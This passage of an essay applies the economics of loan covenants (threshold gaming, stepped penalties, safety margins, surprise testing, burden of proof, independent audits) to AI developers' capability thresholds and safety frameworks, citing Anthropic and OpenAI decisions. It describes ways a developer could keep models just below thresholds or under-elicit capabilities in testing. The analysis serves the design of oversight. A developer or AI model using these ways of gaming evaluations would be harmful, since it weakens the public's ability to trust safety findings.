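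In one of Guttman and Marinovic's illustrations, scaled up to dollars, the project can produce up to $100m, the loan is $45m, closing the project recovers $35m and ρ is 0.6. Suppose each dollar of exaggeration costs 20 cents. If the covenant closes projects with forecasts below $15m, the lender breaks even with D at $62.6m, and managers exaggerate forecasts between $15m and $29.0m. Raising the threshold to $25m lowers D to $60.9m, moves the band to between $25m and $40.3m, and increases the chance that a manager exaggerates from 14.0% to 15.3%.

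Without manipulation, the ideal cut-off would be $25m, because a project with that forecast will produce $35m on average, the same as closing it. With manipulation, the best contract is slightly more lenient and closes projects below about $24.6m. When lying is very cheap, the best contract is stricter instead. At 2 cents per dollar of exaggeration, its cut-off is about $26.5m. Every manager who keeps a project then exaggerates, so closing a few more projects reduces the number who do. If the forecasts are also poor, the best contract may have no covenant.

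Guttman and Marinovic also find that once manipulation is fairly expensive, making it more expensive leads to contracts that borrowers violate more often and that carry lower interest rates. Control based on a reliable report is worth more to the lender, so the borrower can offer more of it in return for a lower rate. Frequent violations can therefore indicate honest reporting. The model is theoretical, and Guttman and Marinovic knew of no test of this prediction.

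An AI developer doesn't get cheaper credit for adopting a stricter safety framework, so the effect that works through D has no obvious counterpart in AI. The simpler result still applies. Lowering a capability threshold changes which models are close to it, but doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to keep them below it.

### Why covenant violations became rarer

Lenders have moved towards looser covenants. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) found in *Losing Control* that the share of American public firms reporting a violation each year fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. By 2016 the average loan had just over 1.5 financial covenants, down from about 2.75 in the late 1990s, and its tightest covenant left about three times as much slack.

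They treat a covenant like a medical test. A violation is a true alarm if the lender responded by raising the interest rate, cutting the credit line, or demanding repayment, an asset sale or new capital, and a false alarm if the lender only granted a waiver. A firm that went bankrupt within a year without having violated a covenant is a case the test missed.

| | 1997–2003 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
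| Firms with a new violation each year | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Firms in distress | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Distressed firms that violated a covenant | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| Other firms that violated a covenant | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The first row can be calculated from the other three. In the early period, it is 0.054 × 0.723 + 0.946 × 0.053 = 8.9%. Griffin and colleagues attribute 61% of the fall to fewer false alarms, 25% to less distress and 14% to covenants missing more of the firms in trouble. They conclude that the trend mostly doesn't reflect lenders losing the ability to monitor distressed borrowers.

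McClane (2020) is more pessimistic in *Reconsidering Creditor Governance in a Time of Financial Alchemy*. Banks now sell most of the loans they make to heavily indebted companies, many of them to funds that repackage the loans for investors, so the banks have less reason to monitor the borrowers. McClane found few signs of lender intervention at companies whose debt had mostly gone to such funds, even when lenders would once have stepped in.

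Both readings fit the table. Healthy firms make up about 95% of the sample, so any change among them dominates the total. But lenders mainly need covenants to catch firms in trouble, and the share of those firms that covenants missed rose from just over a quarter to almost half. Creditors also recovered about 10 percentage points less from bankrupt firms that had not reported a violation in the previous year. Covenants may not explain all of that difference, since a firm that collapses suddenly has less time to violate one and may also leave less for creditors to recover.

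Lenders may have accepted this deliberately. In Griffin and colleagues' model, the best limit t satisfies

(1 − d)/d × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed case) = f₁(t)/f₀(t),

where d is the share of firms in distress, and f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the ratio among distressed and healthy firms. The right-hand side measures how strongly a ratio of exactly t points to distress. Lenders' choices imply that this figure rose from 3.1 to 30.3, so they came to want much stronger evidence before stepping in. Most of the change came from the growing share of large firms and widely shared loans, for which renegotiation costs more. With the mix of firms and loans held constant, it rose only to 5.7.

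Firms might also have become better at managing their ratios. Griffin and colleagues found no increase in bunching over time, but they calculated slack from Dealscan and Compustat, and errors in those databases had hidden the break in debt-to-EBITDA ratios. They suggest that add-backs may have made EBITDA-based covenants less informative after 2012. Fewer false alarms account for most of the decline in violations, but lenders' control over distressed firms seems to have weakened in the last of the three periods they studied.

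### Three small losses in place of a large one

Loosening the limit reduces false alarms, but crossing it still causes a large loss. In the earlier example, a firm needs EBITDA of $100m, its managers lose K = $9m if it falls short, and closing a gap of g costs 0.25·g², so the firm closes any gap of up to $6m.

Suppose the lender splits the loss into three steps of $3m each. If EBITDA falls below $100m, the interest rate rises. Below $94m, the lender also limits spending. It may demand repayment only below $88m. The largest gap worth closing at each step is √(3/0.25), or about $3.5m. The firm with EBITDA of $96m would have to spend $4m to save $3m, so it reports $96m and pays the higher rate.

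| If there is one firm for every $1m of EBITDA | One step of $9m | Three steps of $3m |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap a firm will close | $6m | $3.5m |
| Firms that adjust their EBITDA | About 6 | About 10 |
| Total EBITDA they add | $18m | $18m |
| Total cost of adding it | $18m | $10.4m |

With n equal steps, the largest gap worth closing is √(K/(n·c)). More firms manage their figures because there are more thresholds to stay above, but the total they add stays at K/(2c) for any n. Each adjustment is smaller, so firms have less need for the most harmful methods.

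The lender could go further and charge $0.5m for each $1m of shortfall. Nearly every firm below $100m would then add about $1m to the figure it reports, and a lender that expected this could subtract that amount.

Replacing a single threshold with steps delays the point at which the lender gains full control, unless the lender sets the first step on the safe side of the old threshold, which burdens some healthy firms. Steps also do little if the metric lags behind events, as capital did at the many American banks that fell straight into the worst capital categories before they failed.

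OpenAI's High and Critical levels are steps of this kind, but Critical is a large step because it can halt development. OpenAI's partial pauses on Astra in August 2026 amounted to an intermediate step that its framework didn't include. Adding such a step to the framework would give the company less reason to put off the final decision.

### More than one metric

Lowering the bad-debt provision and recording a sale early gave the firm $4m more EBITDA but no more cash. A second covenant on operating cash flow would catch both moves. It would also catch a firm that relabels wages as restructuring costs, but not one that puts off $4m of research, since that improves both EBITDA and cash flow.

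A covenant is harder to avoid when failing any one of its tests triggers it. Suppose each of two independent tests catches 70% of firms in trouble and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If failing either test triggers the covenant, it catches 91% of troubled firms and wrongly flags almost 10% of healthy ones. If a firm has to fail both, the figures fall to 49% and 0.25%, and a manager has to fix only one number to avoid triggering the covenant. OpenAI read its framework as the second kind of rule, in which certain safeguards applied only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy.

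### A margin on the safe side

A lender that wants EBITDA of at least $100m could require $106m, which lowers the limit from 3.5 to about 3.3. Firms would still overstate EBITDA by up to $6m to reach the new threshold, but every firm that reported $106m would actually have at least $100m. The margin should therefore equal the largest gap a firm will close, √(K/c). Splitting the loss into three steps would reduce that margin to about $3.5m.

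This protects the lender against accounting tricks without requiring it to detect them. However, healthy firms with EBITDA between $100m and $106m now have to spend money to reach the threshold or accept the consequences of missing it. A factory that overproduces would also still do damage.

For an AI developer, the margin has to cover abilities that its tests failed to bring out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more. A better scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's speedup in one coding test from 190 times to 427 times. If a speedup of 400 times were dangerous, a developer testing with the weaker scaffold would need a pass mark below 180 to be safe. Many harmless models would then get safeguards they didn't need.

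### Test dates that nobody can plan for

The firm that repays $14m on 31 December and borrows it back the next week depends on knowing when the lender will test its debt. A lender that picked a day at random from the quarter would almost certainly find debt of $350m. It could also test average debt over the quarter. Either method would catch an honest toy shop that borrows in the autumn to buy stock, so the limit would have to allow for seasonal borrowing.

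Surprise tests are less useful against AI developers, because a model can't lose an ability for a day, but they would stop developers from scheduling tests just before an expected improvement. One surprise test in each half-year isn't enough, since a developer tested in January knows there won't be another test until July. If there is instead a one-in-six chance of a test every month, a test is always possible, but the average wait between a model crossing the threshold and its next test is about six months, compared with three under a fixed half-yearly schedule. Reducing the average to three months takes about twice as many tests.

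### Definitions that one side can't change

Fixed definitions block generous new add-backs and revisions that an AI developer makes with a particular model in mind, but they also block useful corrections. Luneva's estimates suggest that banning changes would be a mistake for loans. Requiring the lender's consent is better, although consent is harder to get when hundreds of investors share the loan.

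Anthropic's early policy shows how a company can drop a promise when nobody outside it has to agree. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under ASL-3 and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, without having publicly defined that level. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The policy did describe abilities that would call for more protection, so the company had some basis for ruling out ASL-4.

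An AI developer has no lender that must approve looser definitions, but it could give an outside body a veto over them or apply them only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. The second option would take little effort and still allow corrections, although a mistake in the rule would affect one more model.

### Clauses aimed at the purpose of a transaction

An anti-avoidance clause disregards steps that a party takes mainly to avoid crossing a threshold. A loan contract could count debt as outstanding if the borrower repays it in the last week of the quarter and borrows it again within two weeks. A law could add together the staff of companies with the same owner. It could also count the compute used to train a model that the developer released openly shortly before building on it, as Casper and colleagues propose.

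Clauses with dates and amounts are easy to apply, but managers can work around them, for example by waiting 15 days to borrow again. A general clause about purpose covers tricks that the drafters didn't foresee. However, the lender or regulator then has to prove a motive, and honest firms can't be sure which transactions are safe. A developer that trains a small student model from a large teacher may be avoiding a compute threshold or may just want a cheaper product, and its internal documents may be the only evidence of its motive.

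### Safeguards unless the developer can rule out a crossing

Another remedy keeps the threshold but changes the burden of proof. Suppose a dangerous ability corresponds to a score of 50 and the developer's test has a margin of error of 20 points. Safeguards begin at a score of 70 if they apply only when the developer has shown that a model crossed the threshold, but at 30 if they apply unless the developer has shown that it did not.

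With a better test, accurate to within 10 points, these figures become 60 and 40. A poor test delays the safeguards under the first rule, so the developer gains by testing less carefully. Under the second rule, a poor test brings the safeguards forward, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. However, the second rule will also apply safeguards to some models that don't need them.

The rule is weaker if the developer can also decide how much doubt is acceptable. It could claim that its test is accurate to within 5 points, or use a survey question that hides how much doubt remains, as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey. Someone has to set the standard of proof before the results come in.

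Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a rule of this kind in the company's 2025 policy. Stronger safeguards applied to a model that reached a threshold and also to one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

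Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to prepare Level 3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were needed. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with the safeguards in May 2025 while still working out whether it needed them.

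OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that the agent was the company's first product at that level. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. The *GPT-5* system card records that OpenAI did the same for one of its next models.

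### How much early action cost

In both cases, the developer accepted safeguards before it had proof that a rule required them. A company determined to stay just short of its thresholds would not have done this. But the model of avoidance predicts little resistance when K is small, so these cases are strong evidence of good faith only if the safeguards were expensive.

Anthropic applied more than 100 security controls to Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model and a rule that two people must approve access to it. It also used other AI models to check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate, expected to wrongly block requests in only a narrow range of traffic, and kept the option of removing the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

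Anthropic had already done much of the work on the safeguards by the time it had to decide. Waiting might have taken more effort than going ahead, since models take longer to judge as they get closer to a threshold, as Anthropic notes. The safeguards allowed it to release Opus 4 without finishing that judgment. The decision was still sensible, but it suggests that companies should build safeguards before they run the decisive tests, because crossing a threshold then requires little extra work and nobody is tempted to dispute the result.

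The burden on OpenAI is harder to judge. It launched the product with the safeguards active, so the classification didn't stop the release. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by the writer of a website that analyses developers' safety claims, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that its framework requires for a High classification. If OpenAI lacked them, it had accepted only part of the burden.

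According to the same post, in *ChatGPT Agent*, the new product performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. OpenAI may have become more cautious between the two releases, or the agent's ability to use tools may have justified a different classification. But if o3 was about as capable, OpenAI classed the agent as High before there was proof that it had reached that level, but after o3 already had similar capability.

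These cases show that developers will sometimes act early when the safeguards are ready and the product can still go on sale. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant months of delay. The pauses around Astra in 2026 are better evidence, since OpenAI stopped valuable work before it had reached a conclusion.

### Measurement by someone who doesn't gain from the result

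All the remedies above work better if whoever does the measuring loses nothing when a threshold is crossed. An independent evaluator can try harder to bring out a model's abilities, fix the scoring rule in advance, and question staff who gave reassuring answers as well as those who didn't. In Guttman and Marinovic's terms, independent evaluation raises m, the cost of each dollar of exaggeration, and so makes a strict limit worth having.

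Outside evaluation takes money and time, and the developer has to trust outsiders with its secrets. The evaluator also has to be about as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the people who built it, or the scores will be too low even if nobody intended it.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to going beyond occasional outside tests by using embedded evaluators, outsiders who do their checking from inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match this. An evaluator inside the company could see versions of a model that are never released to the public, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. But both commitments are voluntary, so they depend on the companies' continued goodwill, unlike a lender's right to inspect a borrower's accounts.

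State law could make outside audits mandatory instead of leaving them to voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted, makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire one. A law that required audits would still have to settle who picks and pays the auditor, because an auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to keep that developer happy. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors usually have many clients and answer to a regulator.

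Control over publication matters as much as evaluators' access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI each had the power to hold back METR's findings about their models, though neither is known to have used it. If evaluators complete ten reviews and developers block the two damning ones, the public sees eight favourable reviews and has no way of knowing about the others.

A developer may have good reasons to cut trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker, from an evaluator's report. It could keep that right and still give up the power to block publication. If the developer announced each review before the work began and agreed to a publication date, outsiders would notice if the report never appeared. The evaluator could also mark each cut and give the reason for it.
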